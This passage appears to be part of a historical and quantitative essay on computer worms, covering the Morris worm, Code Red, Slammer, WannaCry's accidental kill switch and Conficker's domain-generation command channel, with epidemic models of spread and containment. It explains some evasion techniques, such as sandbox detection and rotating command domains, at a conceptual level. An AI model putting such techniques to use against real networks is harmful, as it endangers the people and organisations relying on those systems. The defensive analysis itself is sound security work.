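Officials and experts who met on 8 November concluded that the quick recovery was due almost entirely to informal contacts among Unix specialists. After another break-in later that month, DARPA founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) to coordinate responses to future attacks. In *The Internet Worm*, Spafford (1989) complained that it had apparently made little effort to recruit from universities and industry, where the solution to the worm had come from.

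### The figure of 6,000 machines

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 machines, but there was no central count. Spafford's 2003 paper *A Failure to Learn from the Past* cites "some estimates" of 3,000 to 6,000, or 5 to 10% of the Internet. At the time of the attack, the Internet had about 60,000 machines, a round number from a talk given a few weeks earlier. Since 6,000 is exactly a tenth of that, it looks more like a guessed percentage than a count.

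The other estimates conflict. Spafford wrote in an earlier analysis that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, which would be under 3,000, whereas Orman says that it hit at least one in 20. She also notes that sites repaired their own machines without systematically mapping where the worm had been. The few local figures are also rough. SRI found the worm on between a third and a half of the machines it had shut down, so perhaps 40 to 60. The total therefore can't be stated much more precisely than "a few thousand."

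Even if we knew the exact percentage, we could infer little from it about how far a worm can spread. The worm could infect only machines that were very similar to one another, and most of the Internet ran something else. Spafford credits this variety with keeping the infection to 10% at most, and he thought that the Internet had become less varied by 2003. Orman estimates that the Internet of 2003 was a thousand times the size of the one Morris attacked. In 1988, professionals ran most of the machines, and a single mailing list of some 300 people could coordinate much of the response. A similar worm on a later network could therefore have infected many more machines, with far fewer people able to remove it.

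### Recall

Recall is the ability to stop a program's copies after releasing them. It requires copies that obey a stop command, a way for the command to reach them, and somebody to send it in time. The Xerox researchers had the first two but sent the command a night late, while Morris's worm had no stop command.

The worm had no code for receiving orders. The closest thing it had to a command channel was a one-byte message that about one copy in 15 tried to send to a computer at Berkeley. The message's purpose is unknown, and a coding mistake kept it from ever going out. Even if it had worked, the worm's author could at most have learned which machines were infected.

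A stop command would have worked against Morris's other aims. The Xerox worms ran on machines whose owners had agreed to host them, so it did no harm if anybody in the building could stop them. Morris expected administrators to fight his worm, and a command that anyone could send would have let them stop it easily. He could have restricted the command to himself, for example with a secret code, but copies on overloaded machines sometimes couldn't connect even to each other, so many might never have received it.

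Another possibility was to send a second program to find and stop the first. Shoch and Hupp mention Creeper, an experimental program of the early 1970s that moved between computers on the Arpanet, the Internet's forerunner. A later version also copied itself, and a program called Reaper searched the network for the copies and logged them out. A similar program could have pursued the Morris worm, but it might have had to break into machines as the worm had done, and it would have added to the traffic.

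Morris could only ask other people for help. When he saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth, who sent the anonymous warning at 3:34. Seeley calls it the first message to describe the finger attack, even briefly. The first full description reached Spafford's mailing list 16 hours later, so prompt delivery of Sudduth's warning might have saved administrators most of a day.

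According to Seeley, the warning got stuck at a gateway that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. The court and Spafford blame congestion, which may also have contributed. Even a prompt warning would not have called the worm back, because administrators at hundreds of sites would each have had to read an anonymous note whose sender hoped it was "a hoax", believe it, and repair their own machines.

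### Intent and the conviction

Spafford thinks it unlikely that Morris released the worm by accident or meant it to stay small, because starting it required a complicated command and it had no way to stop spreading. He considers the motive unknown. The court says that Morris wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, with a worm that would spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed. The overload at least fits that account, since it ruined any chance of staying hidden. Whatever Morris intended, dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site, by the court's figures.

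In January 1990 a jury found Morris guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. (Spafford gives the fine as $10,500, probably by mistake.) The law applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses" certain computers without authorisation and thereby causes losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the losses as well as the access.

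The court disagreed, mainly because of how Congress had changed the law. The 1984 version used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and once for the damage. In 1986, Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and used it only for the access. Morris pointed out that some neighbouring provisions repeat the requirement only because they set a different standard for each part. The court answered that the 1984 version had repeated the same standard, so Congress knew how to apply one standard to both parts when it wanted to.

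Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorisation, because he had legitimate accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail and use the finger service. The court replied that he had used neither program for anything like its intended purpose, and that his worm had guessed passwords to enter computers where he had no account. It upheld the conviction, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

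Under this ruling, a person who deliberately releases a worm into other people's computers is responsible for the damage, even if it is far greater than they expected. The access must still be intentional. Congress had wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access, but this did not help Morris because he had designed his program to break in. The exclusion would be more useful to someone whose agent attacked a target it had not been assigned, at least under the 1986 wording.

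## Limiting spread: patches, filters, isolation and stop switches

Researchers tracked the worms of 2001 and 2003 much more closely than the Morris worm, whose victims nobody counted while it spread. The early growth of the later worms fits an equation epidemiologists use for contagious diseases. Defenders can use it to work out what they have to change to stop a worm, and how quickly.

### The growth equation

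Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per hour at the very start, when hardly any others have the worm. Then

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

The left side is the rate at which the infected share grows. On the right, the factor a appears because every infected machine searches for others, so twice as many copies search twice as fast. The factor 1 − a is the share the worm has not reached yet. A copy that infects two machines an hour at the start will infect only one an hour once half the machines have the worm, because half the machines it finds are already infected.

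*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001, and estimated K at 1.8 per hour. The table shows the equation's results for that K, starting from a single copy among 359,000 vulnerable machines.

| Share infected | Time since the first copy |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4 hours 33 minutes |
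| 10% | 5 hours 53 minutes |
| 50% | 7 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 99% | 9 hours 40 minutes |

The number of copies follows an S-shaped curve over time, staying close to zero for hours, rising steeply and then levelling off. Early on, the number doubles every 23 minutes. The worm takes nearly half of the total time to reach 1% of the machines, and it is easiest to stop but hardest to notice during that period.

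For a worm that picks addresses at random, K is the number of addresses it tries per hour multiplied by the share of addresses that have a vulnerable machine. Lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre, give the example of a machine that tries 250 addresses, 2% of which run the vulnerable software, so it reaches five vulnerable machines. K falls if there are fewer vulnerable machines or if fewer of the attempts get through.

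### The reproduction number

The equation assumes that nobody cleans an infected machine, so every worm eventually reaches every vulnerable machine. If people do clean machines, whether the worm keeps spreading depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of machines that one infected machine infects before somebody cleans it or cuts it off. At the start of an outbreak, R is K multiplied by the time a machine stays infected. For example, if each machine infects 0.8 others an hour and stays infected for five hours, R is 4.

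Suppose a share p of the vulnerable machines becomes immune, for example because their owners install the patch. The worm's hits on those machines fail, so each copy produces only R(1 − p) new copies. The infection dies out if that number is below 1, so p must exceed 1 − 1/R. If R is 4, more than 75% of the machines must be immune. The rest are then safe from a large outbreak even though they still have the flaw.

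Each defence changes a different part of R. The table applies them to the same example.

| Measure | What it changes | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 4 |
| Patch half of the vulnerable machines | Fewer machines to infect | 2 |
| Block half of the worm's contacts by filtering or isolation | Fewer attempts get through | 2 |
| Clean machines after 2.5 hours instead of 5 | Less time to infect others | 2 |
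| Any two of the three measures | | 1 |
| All three | | 0.5 |
| A stop switch that every copy obeys | All copies at once | 0 |

The effects multiply, so several mediocre defences can together end an outbreak that none of them could end alone.

Cleaning a machine without patching it is much less useful, because the worm can infect it again. The growth equation then gains a term for cleaned machines, and the infected share settles at the level where machines are infected as fast as they are cleaned. That level is also 1 − 1/R, so in the example about 75% of the machines would have the worm at any given time, however long people kept cleaning.

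### Code Red and the speed of patching

Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw 23 days before Code Red's main outbreak on 19 July 2001. The worm still infected more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* (Moore, Shannon and claffy, 2002). An almost identical version had started a week earlier but spread little because its random-number generator always began from the same value. Every copy therefore tried the same addresses in the same order and mostly hit machines that were already infected or not vulnerable.

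Code Red stopped spreading at midnight on 19 July because its author had programmed it to spread only until the 19th of each month. This date limit acted as an imperfect stop switch. Machines with wrong clocks kept the worm alive, and it broke out again on 1 August.

Administrators therefore had almost two weeks' warning of the second outbreak, along with a great deal of press coverage. Estimates of how many used it vary widely:

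- Staniford and colleagues found that K had dropped from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour. If patching was the only cause, about 60% of the vulnerable machines had gone.
- Moore and colleagues checked the software on a random sample of the infected machines every day. Only 32% had the patch when the worm returned.
- The second outbreak infected about 275,000 addresses on its first day, which is 23% fewer than the first.

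The daily check is the best evidence of patching, because it examined the software itself. K could have dropped further for other reasons. For instance, some internet providers blocked web traffic to and from their customers, which lowers K without patching any software.

Even 60% immunity would have been far too little. If an infected server stayed infected for a day, a K of 1.8 gives an R of about 43, so nearly 98% of the machines would have had to be immune. Patching at the speed of 2001 could slow the second outbreak but could not prevent it. The patched share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm had returned.

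Some owners probably didn't know they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening, which is not how real web servers behave. Moore and colleagues suspect that many were office computers running a web server their users had never asked for. Patching also varied by country, and by 14 August 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

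Cleaning was easy by comparison, because Code Red existed only in memory and a restart removed it. But the restart left the machine just as vulnerable. Once a worm has reached nearly all its targets, each vulnerable machine receives about K attacks an hour. At 1.8 an hour, a restarted server would have had an average of 33 minutes before the next attack. Many machines caught the worm again while their administrators were installing the patch.

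### Welchia, a worm that installed patches

For a while, the most effective check on Code Red was an unrelated worm, Code Red II, which attacked the same flaw from 4 August and suppressed the original. Its author had programmed it to stop running on 1 October, and Code Red came back afterwards, as lecture notes from ICIR show.

In August 2003, someone tried to use one worm to protect computers from another. The Blaster worm was spreading through a flaw in Windows. Welchia, also known as Nachi, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. It was also meant to delete itself in 2004. In theory, this is an excellent defence because it cleans and patches a machine in one step without the owner's help.

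Welchia searched for machines by sending test messages to huge numbers of addresses. The traffic overwhelmed many of the networks that Welchia was meant to protect, including the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. Welchia also restarted people's computers without their users' permission.

The traffic came partly from the method itself. A repairing worm that starts later than the harmful one has to search faster to catch up, which usually means more traffic. It also has to break into every machine it repairs, without testing whether the patch suits that machine.

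### Slammer and late filters

Filters drop a worm's messages in transit, which reduces its contacts with other machines without touching the infected ones. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, was almost ideal for filtering, but filters still failed to stop it.

When the Slammer worm began to spread, a patch had been available for about six months. The worm fitted into one 404-byte message, so it could send copies as fast as the network would carry them, whereas Code Red had to open a connection and wait for each target to answer. A machine infected with Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average, compared with about 11 for Code Red. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total.

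In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to the same researchers' technical report, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*. At that speed one copy infects another about every 12 seconds, so defenders would have had to cut off each machine within 12 seconds to keep R below 1. (The report also gives K as 7 per minute, which would mean doubling every 6 seconds, so one of the two figures is slightly off.)

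The Slammer worm sent all its messages to port 1434, one of the numbered channels through which a computer receives traffic. Hardly anyone used that port for anything important, so administrators could block it without much harm, and many did so within an hour. By then nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected, so the filters did nothing to limit the spread. But they relieved the network congestion that caused almost all of Slammer's damage, including cash machine outages and cancelled flights.

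Blocking a worm causes more disruption when it uses a channel that people need. Code Red spread over port 80, which carries ordinary web traffic, so a site that closed the port also cut off access to its public website. Halfway through the outbreak, a filter on a university router blocked the main source of data for researchers measuring Code Red.

A worm can also spread by more than one route, as the Morris worm did. Nimda, which appeared in September 2001, used at least five, including email, shared folders and the back doors left by Code Red II. Filtering one route removes only that route's contribution to K. Full isolation blocks every route, but it also keeps out patches, as administrators found in 1988.

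### How fast and how complete a quarantine must be

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to study what is needed to contain a worm by blocking its traffic. They modelled their worm on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines among the roughly 4.3 billion internet addresses. Each infected machine tried ten random addresses a second and immediately infected any vulnerable machine it reached. The researchers ran each case at least 100 times and measured the share of vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours. Because a worm that finds several targets early can spread much further in that time, they used the level that 95% of runs stayed below. They counted containment as fully effective if no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected.

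They compared two kinds of blocking. Address blocking drops all traffic from a machine known to be infected. Content blocking drops any message that contains a recognisable piece of the worm, whichever machine sends it. In the first version of the simulation, every machine on the internet took part and received each update at the same time.

Address blocking had to react within 20 minutes, and content blocking within two hours. The simulated worm infects about three machines an hour, so a copy blocked after 20 minutes has infected one other on average (R = 1). If the reaction takes longer, the worm keeps growing, because each newly infected machine also has more than 20 minutes to infect others before it is blocked. The 20-minute limit is probably a little strict for the real Code Red, since an infection rate (K) of 1.8 machines an hour gives a limit of 33 minutes.

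Content blocking can start later and still work because one update stops every copy, including those on machines that nobody has identified yet. Its success depends only on the share of machines the worm has reached when the update arrives. That share was still under 1% after two hours, but by four hours it was 55% in an average run and up to 80% in an unlucky one.

Address blocking works with ordinary equipment, and people can use it without understanding the worm. Content blocking requires a person or program to find a pattern that identifies the worm and does not occur in normal traffic. If the worm changes its form, that pattern stops working. If every copy is different enough to need its own pattern, content blocking is no better than address blocking.

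Faster worms leave much less time. If a worm tries 100 addresses a second, defenders must start blocking addresses within three minutes, or content within 18 minutes, to hold it to 10% of the machines. At 1,000 addresses a second, content blocking has to start within two minutes. Scaling the original two-hour limit to Slammer's growth rate gives about 75 seconds, but the first real filters took most of an hour.

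The researchers then stopped assuming that everyone takes part. They used a map of the internet from the day of the Code Red outbreak and allowed two hours for content blocking to begin.

| Who blocks the worm | Result for a worm like Code Red after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Customer networks in 75% of the internet's component networks | More than 25% infected |
| The 20 largest internet providers | A minority infected |
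| The 40 largest internet providers | Less than 5% infected |

A company that filters traffic at its own border mainly protects itself. Filtering by a few large providers limits spread more than filtering by thousands of customers, because so much traffic crosses the providers' networks. The ten largest carried almost 90% of the paths between vulnerable machines.

But even the 100 largest providers could not keep the infection below 18% against a worm that tries 100 addresses a second, no matter how quickly they reacted. They covered 98.9% of the paths between individual machines. Without blocking, a machine running this worm would infect about 28 others an hour, so the remaining 1.1% of paths still allow about 0.3 infections an hour. Over 24 hours with no cleaning, that rate multiplies the worm nearly two thousandfold. If each machine were cleaned and patched within three hours, it would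 infect slightly fewer than one other on average through the open paths, and the worm would die out. The simulation deliberately leaves out cleaning because administrators had failed to respond to Code Red within a day. Near-perfect blocking of a fast worm therefore mainly gives people time to repair machines.

The most important assumption is that the set of vulnerable machines is fixed. No one patches during the simulated day, which makes the results slightly too pessimistic. But the worm also never finds new vulnerabilities, and one that could would enlarge the set as it spread. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines doubles K and cuts the 20 minutes to 10.

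The model also has the worm choose its targets at random. Code Red II chose seven out of eight targets from addresses near its own, where machines are more likely to run the same software. A worm like that can have an R below 1 on the internet as a whole and well above 1 inside one large company. The simulated system also never blocks an uninfected machine by mistake, but a real system that had to decide within minutes sometimes would.

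### WannaCry and the accidental stop switch

WannaCry, a file-locking worm, spread through a Windows flaw on 12 May 2017. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's health service reports that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. At least 80 of the 236 English trusts, which run hospitals and other services, were affected. Microsoft had released a fix almost two months earlier, but every infected health organisation was still running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows, according to Penningtons' *the National Audit Office investigation into the Wannacry ransomware attack*.

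Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, describes how the attack stopped in MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). He obtained a copy of the program and ran it on a test machine. The program tried to contact an unregistered internet domain, so he registered the domain. He had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year, because an unregistered domain in a hostile program is often part of a botnet's command channel, and its new owner can count the infected machines that contact it.

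Before doing any damage, WannaCry tried to connect to this domain. If the connection succeeded, the program quit. Otherwise, it locked the files and looked for other machines. Registering the domain therefore made every new copy in the world quit. Hutchins did not know this for several hours. An employee who read the code that evening initially told him that the registration had set off the encryption. Hutchins then tested the program himself, and was delighted to find that it did nothing when the domain was reachable and locked his test machine's files when the domain was blocked.

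WannaCry's stop switch may not have been intentional. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some of the sandboxes researchers use to study hostile programs answer requests for any domain, even one that does not exist, so an answer from a nonexistent domain suggests that the program is being studied. Another program, Necurs, runs the same test with five random domains, whereas WannaCry used a single fixed one that anybody could register.

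The domain cut K in the equation to almost nothing without anyone patching, filtering or cleaning a machine. It also protected organisations that had done nothing to protect themselves. The National Audit Office reports that between 15 May and mid-September, health officials found 92 more organisations whose computers had contacted the domain. Some of those contacts probably came from security staff running checks, but any real copies of the worm would otherwise have started locking files.

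The attack had begun at about nine in the morning, British time, so the worm had at least five and a half hours to spread before the domain worked. Of the 37 trusts that it infected and locked out of their devices, 32 were in two of the health service's regions. According to Professional Security, NHS England believes that those regions suffered more because the worm reached them early. The switch did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

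The protection also depended on a working connection to the domain, as Hutchins's own test showed. An administrator who cut a network off from the internet, or blocked the domain because it looked suspicious, would have removed the protection from any vulnerable machine inside. Hutchins also had to keep his servers running while they came close to their maximum load.

He warned that the authors could delete the check and release the worm again, and urged everyone to install the patch. Defenders had also registered domains against Conficker eight years earlier, but they did that to keep its operators from sending commands.

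## Conficker: cutting off the operator without cleaning the machines

Conficker could spread on its own, but it needed orders from its operators to do anything else. From early 2009, defenders stopped the operators from sending orders to most infected computers. Millions of those computers still remained infected, and the worm kept spreading to others.

### A patched flaw, weak passwords and USB sticks

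The worm first got into computers through a flaw in the Windows service that shares files and printers. Microsoft had published the fix on 23 October 2008, about four weeks before Conficker appeared. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. For most of 20 November 2008, detectors at SRI, a Californian research institute, picked up about 3,000 infected computers an hour, mostly carrying older malware. The hourly number began to rise that evening and reached 115,000 by nine the next morning.

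The first version, A, chose internet addresses at random. Because of a programming mistake, two of the 32 binary digits in an address never changed, so the worm tried fewer than a quarter of all addresses, according to Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*.

Version B could also spread in two ways that did not need the flaw. It tried more than 240 common passwords on shared folders, and it copied itself to USB sticks. When someone plugged in an infected stick, Windows offered an option labelled "Open folder to view files", and choosing it ran the worm. A stick could carry the worm to machines that no scan could reach, or back to a machine that had just been cleaned. Some hospital equipment was reinfected this way.

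The table uses SRI's letters for the versions (Microsoft's are different, and SRI's have no D).

| Version | First seen | How it looked for orders or updates |
|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 domain names a day |
| B | 29 December 2008 | A different 250 names a day |
| B++ | Mid-February 2009 | As B, plus a way to update without a domain name |
| C | Late February or early March 2009 | 500 names a day from a list of 50,000, plus direct exchange between infected machines |
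| E | 7 April 2009 | Direct exchange between infected machines |

### A list that both sides could compute

Because defenders can block a fixed address, machines infected with Conficker computed new ones every day. Version A got the date from a well-known website such as Google and put it into a formula that produced 250 domain names, so every machine with the same date got the same list. Each machine tried the names every three hours. If a server at one of them offered a program from the operators, the machine ran it.

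The operators could compute the list too, and they needed to register only one name on it. Blocking that name afterwards would have achieved little, because the next day's list was different.

But anyone who extracted the formula from the worm could also compute the lists, months ahead. Researchers did so, registered names before the operators could, and pointed them at "sinkholes", servers that record which machines make contact. On 27 December 2008, two days before version B came out, SRI's sinkhole received two requests in that version's format, one from Kyiv and one from Buenos Aires. Porras and colleagues suspected that the requests might lead to the people who wrote the worm, perhaps through a test program.

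The researchers could not use the domains they owned to make infected machines delete the worm, because the machines accepted only programs signed with the operators' secret key. Copies of WannaCry, by contrast, quit as soon as they could reach a certain domain, whoever owned it. The law was another obstacle to remote cleaning. Rodney Joffe of Neustar, which managed .biz domains, complained that rules against running programs on other people's computers also prevented defenders from releasing the equivalent of a vaccine.

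### Holding 500 names a day

At first, researchers registered the domain names by hand and paid for them themselves. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that one company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day, which matches the combined lists of Conficker A and B. Rick Wesson of Support Intelligence ran up credit card debt doing this, according to *Conquering Worm* in Metro Silicon Valley. If a name cost $10, the defenders would have needed $5,000 a day to stop an operator who needed only $10.

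In late 2008 the security company FireEye had tried a similar defence against another botnet, Srizbi, by registering the domain names the botnet was going to use. FireEye could afford to do this for only about two weeks, and then Srizbi's operators regained control.

The Conficker defenders avoided this by getting the registries to help. A registry manages all the names with a particular ending, such as .com, and can withhold a name from sale without anyone buying it. The three companies that managed the five endings used by version A agreed to help at a meeting in Atlanta on 3 February 2009, and ICANN, which coordinates domain names, waived its fees. China's registry joined too. By 12 February, when the defenders announced themselves as the Conficker Working Group, they had registered every name for the next ten days.

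The defenders still had to avoid mistakes. If they miss each domain name with probability e, independently of the others, their chance of holding all n names is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table shows this chance over 30 days.

| Names to hold each day | If they miss 1 in 10,000 | If they miss 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 250 (version A) | 47% | 99.3% |
| 500 (versions A and B) | 22% | 98.5% |
| 50,000 (version C) | Practically zero | 22% |

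The first error rate is close to the group's own in its early weeks, when it missed one name on 10 March and another on 17 March. About 21,000 names had come up since the Atlanta meeting, so it had missed roughly one in 10,000. (The Rendon Group elsewhere reports three missed names. The third may explain why some machines had already upgraded to version C on 5 March.) Even at that rate, the group was more likely than not to miss a name within a month.

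The operators got version C onto nearly a million computers, but several million machines still had version A or B and remained out of their reach. A member of the group wrote on 19 March that the group had "lost the battle from a/b to c", which was too pessimistic.

### 50,000 names and direct exchange

From 1 April, version C would produce 50,000 domain names a day under about 110 endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. The Working Group had less than three weeks to organise the blocking. ICANN contacted the national registries, many of which had never dealt with an emergency like this. Most cooperated, but a few said that blocking the names would break their countries' rules, and some wanted a court order. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries "does not scale", since the operators could lengthen the list much more easily than the defenders could block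 it.

A longer list also contains more names that already belong to somebody. This had been a problem even with the shorter lists. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines contacting it could have slowed or shut down the company's website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes.

In one respect, version C was easier to contain. Each machine tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so if defenders missed one name, the operators could use it to reach only about 1% of the machines that day. With version A, they could reach every machine online through one name. To reach half the C machines in a day through names alone, they would have needed about 69.

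The operators didn't need to reach half of the machines, however, because C machines could find one another and pass on updates directly. Updating 1% of a million machines would give the operators 10,000 from which the update could spread. Some members of the Working Group thought the 50,000 names were a "red herring" to keep defenders busy.

Nothing unusual happened on 1 April, despite widespread alarm in the press. The Rendon Group says the defenders had blocked all the domain names, but this is hard to reconcile with some registries' refusal to block them. A safer claim is that no update is known to have reached the machines through a domain name that day.

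A week later the operators used direct exchange to send version E to machines infected with version C. Version E installed a program that sent spam and another that displayed fake virus warnings. Scientific American reported that the warnings advertised a $50 program as the only cure. Version E deleted itself on 3 May and left version C in place, so the operators may have rented out the machines for a month.

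*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought the fake anti-virus program. Those sales can't all have come through Conficker, because version C was on only about a million machines and nearly all their owners would have had to buy it. The figure probably covers all sales by the criminal ring behind the program, which made $72 million.

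### Containment without eradication

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the Working Group. Nearly all said they had kept the operators from using the botnet for a major attack. Those who considered cleaning the infected machines a goal described that effort with phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched". One member thought the task was impossible and the group should never have taken it on.

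The members were judging their own work, and core members also reviewed the draft. Their claim of success needs qualifying, because version E shows that the operators could still reach the machines with version C. But apart from the slips in March, the defenders kept the operators from reaching the much larger number with A and B. The members' admission of failure is easier to believe, since they had little to gain from it and the sinkholes kept recording infected machines.

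Blocking a domain name helps contain Conficker but does almost nothing to eradicate it, because the machine that tries to contact that domain is still infected. If the blocking stops, the operators can regain control, so defenders have to keep blocking for as long as enough infected machines remain to be worth using.

Conficker kept spreading after its domain names were blocked, because it needed orders to send spam or install a new version but not to search for other computers. In May 2009, with the operators largely cut off, the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for a second time. Cutting a command channel prevents only the actions for which a program needs orders, so it would not have stopped the Morris worm, which took no orders.

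### Counting the infected machines

Estimates of Conficker's size vary widely. In early February 2009, Porras and colleagues estimated that version A was active on fewer than one million machines and version B on fewer than three million. An F-Secure employee estimated 15 million at the peak, and PBS's *Book chronicles fight to save web from sophisticated computer worm* gives at least 12 million over the worm's lifetime. A year after the worm appeared, the Rendon Group gave a range of five to 13 million for A and B.

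Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of machines infected at one time with the number ever infected. The larger problem is that sinkholes record internet addresses, not machines, and many internet providers regularly change their customers' addresses. In Germany the address typically changed every 24 hours, so one infected computer could look like seven in a week, while a Dutch customer might keep the same address for months. In 2009 the sinkholes recorded 223 million addresses, about 15 times the highest estimate of infected machines.

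Counting addresses can also undercount machines, because computers behind the same router usually share one address. In India, whole providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Asghari and colleagues left the country out of their analysis because they could not correct for this.

F-Secure tried to avoid the problem by using a number that each machine sent to the sinkholes, which was supposed to show how many others it had infected. But Conficker closed the Windows flaw to rival programs and left it open to itself, so it could enter the same machine repeatedly and count each entry. Machines at 174,000 addresses in Chile reported a total of 68.7 million infections, far more than any estimate for the whole world.

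Asghari and colleagues instead used the average number of different addresses per hour. Few addresses change within an hour, so this largely avoids counting a machine twice. The hourly average misses machines that do not make contact during a given hour, so it cannot give the total, but it works well for measuring how quickly the total rises or falls.

### Six years of clean-up

Asghari and colleagues used sinkhole records from February 2009 to September 2014 to track infections in 62 countries. For each country, they fitted an S-shaped growth curve, like Code Red's, followed by a decline at a constant percentage rate. The peaks clustered around the end of 2010, almost two years after the Working Group started blocking domain names.

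After the peak, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year in the median country. The slowest countries managed about 23% and the fastest over 50%. In the median case, the number of infected machines t weeks after the peak is

H·e^(−0.009t)

where H is the number at the peak. It halves every 77 weeks and takes almost ten years to fall to 1% of H. Over those ten years, defenders would have to hold 1.8 million names for versions A and B alone.

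Several governments and industry groups set up national centres to speed up the cleanup of infected machines. The centres collected sinkhole data, told internet providers which customers had infections, and offered help with removal. Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect of the centres on Conficker's growth, peak or decline. Only a handful of countries had such centres, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. Staff in Germany also said much of the country's response to Conficker had come before its centre opened.

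Containment may also have made cleaning seem less urgent. Providers have to pay to contact customers, and they may have decided that a worm without an operator did not justify the expense. In February 2014, Jisc (2014), which supports British universities' networks, turned off its own monitoring for Conficker because the threat was low and the system produced only a handful of alerts a day. Jisc continued to pass on reports from others.

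The decision made sense for Conficker itself, but an infected machine was likely to have other problems. Asghari and colleagues compared the Conficker sinkhole records with those for Gameover Zeus, a more recent and more dangerous botnet. About 15% of the Gameover Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap is uncertain because addresses change, and a day-by-day comparison gave 6%, which is still high for two rare infections.

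Unlicensed copies of Windows seem to have mattered much more than the national centres. Infections per user of a vulnerable Windows version peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in otherwise similar countries with low rates. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable Windows. A correlation between countries can't prove that missing updates were the cause, but that explanation fits the way the worm spread.

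Conficker could be hard to remove, even for owners who tried, because it disabled Windows updates and blocked the websites of security companies. According to the Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, various organisations found that machines they had cleaned were infected again after a restart. Two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings.

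In many countries, infections declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so people with Conficker were apparently slower than average to replace their computers. Some of the decline in infections probably came from people throwing old machines away rather than cleaning them. In CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete*, Asghari said the remaining users "might remain infected forever".

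Nearly a million machines still had the worm when the study appeared in 2015. In an October 2015 article now on DomainTools' website, Farsight Security reported that more than 700,000 infected addresses were still requesting instructions. In 2017, according to CyberScoop, Trend Micro predicted that Conficker would persist as long as organisations kept old, unsupported systems. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives a figure of up to 500,000 infected machines.

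If the number of infected machines had fallen by 37% a year from one million in September 2014, only about 100,000 would have remained by July 2019. An estimate of 500,000 implies a decline of only about 13% a year. The estimates come from different methods, so the slowdown may not be real, but it would be expected if the most neglected computers stayed infected longest. Security companies' statistics do not settle the matter because they depend on where each company has customers, as eWeek's *Venerable Conficker Worm Survives on Obsolete Legacy Systems* points out. MalwareBazaar, a public collection of hostile programs, lists a Conficker sample last seen on 28 August 2025, which suggests that copies still circulate but does not show how many machines are infected.

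### Why the operators gave up

The blocking may deserve less credit than the Working Group gave it, because the operators could have stopped for other reasons, and the Rendon Group lists several. Attention from the press and security experts may have frightened them. They may have been waiting for a buyer, testing how defenders would respond, or distracting attention from other botnets.

Jon Clay of Trend Micro told CyberScoop that the people who wrote such worms mainly wanted notoriety. This is hard to reconcile with version E, which seems to have been an attempt to make money. Whoever was behind it also had reason to fear the police. In 2011, the FBI and police in other countries arrested several people connected with the fake anti-virus ring. The Rendon Group's report, published that January, says nobody had publicly identified Conficker's author.

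Version C provides the best evidence for the objection. The operators had shown in April 2009 that they could update machines infected with this version without using domain names. In December, sinkholes still recorded 300,000 to 400,000 IP addresses with version C infections, but the operators had released nothing new since version E. Blocking domain names therefore can't explain why the operators abandoned machines they could still reach.

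The evidence that the blocking worked is stronger for versions A and B. In March, the operators used gaps in the blocking to install version C, so they wanted access to those machines. Some members of the Working Group believed that a determined operator would eventually have found another domain name that the defenders had failed to block. If so, the defence succeeded partly because the operators stopped looking before the defenders made another mistake.

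## Adaptive worms: which old defences still work

Conficker's developers had to write a new version whenever they wanted the worm to break in by another route. An adaptive worm works out its own attack for each machine it reaches. In June 2026 a team led from the University of Toronto published an experiment with such a worm, and the results help to show which older defences would still work.

### The Toronto experiment

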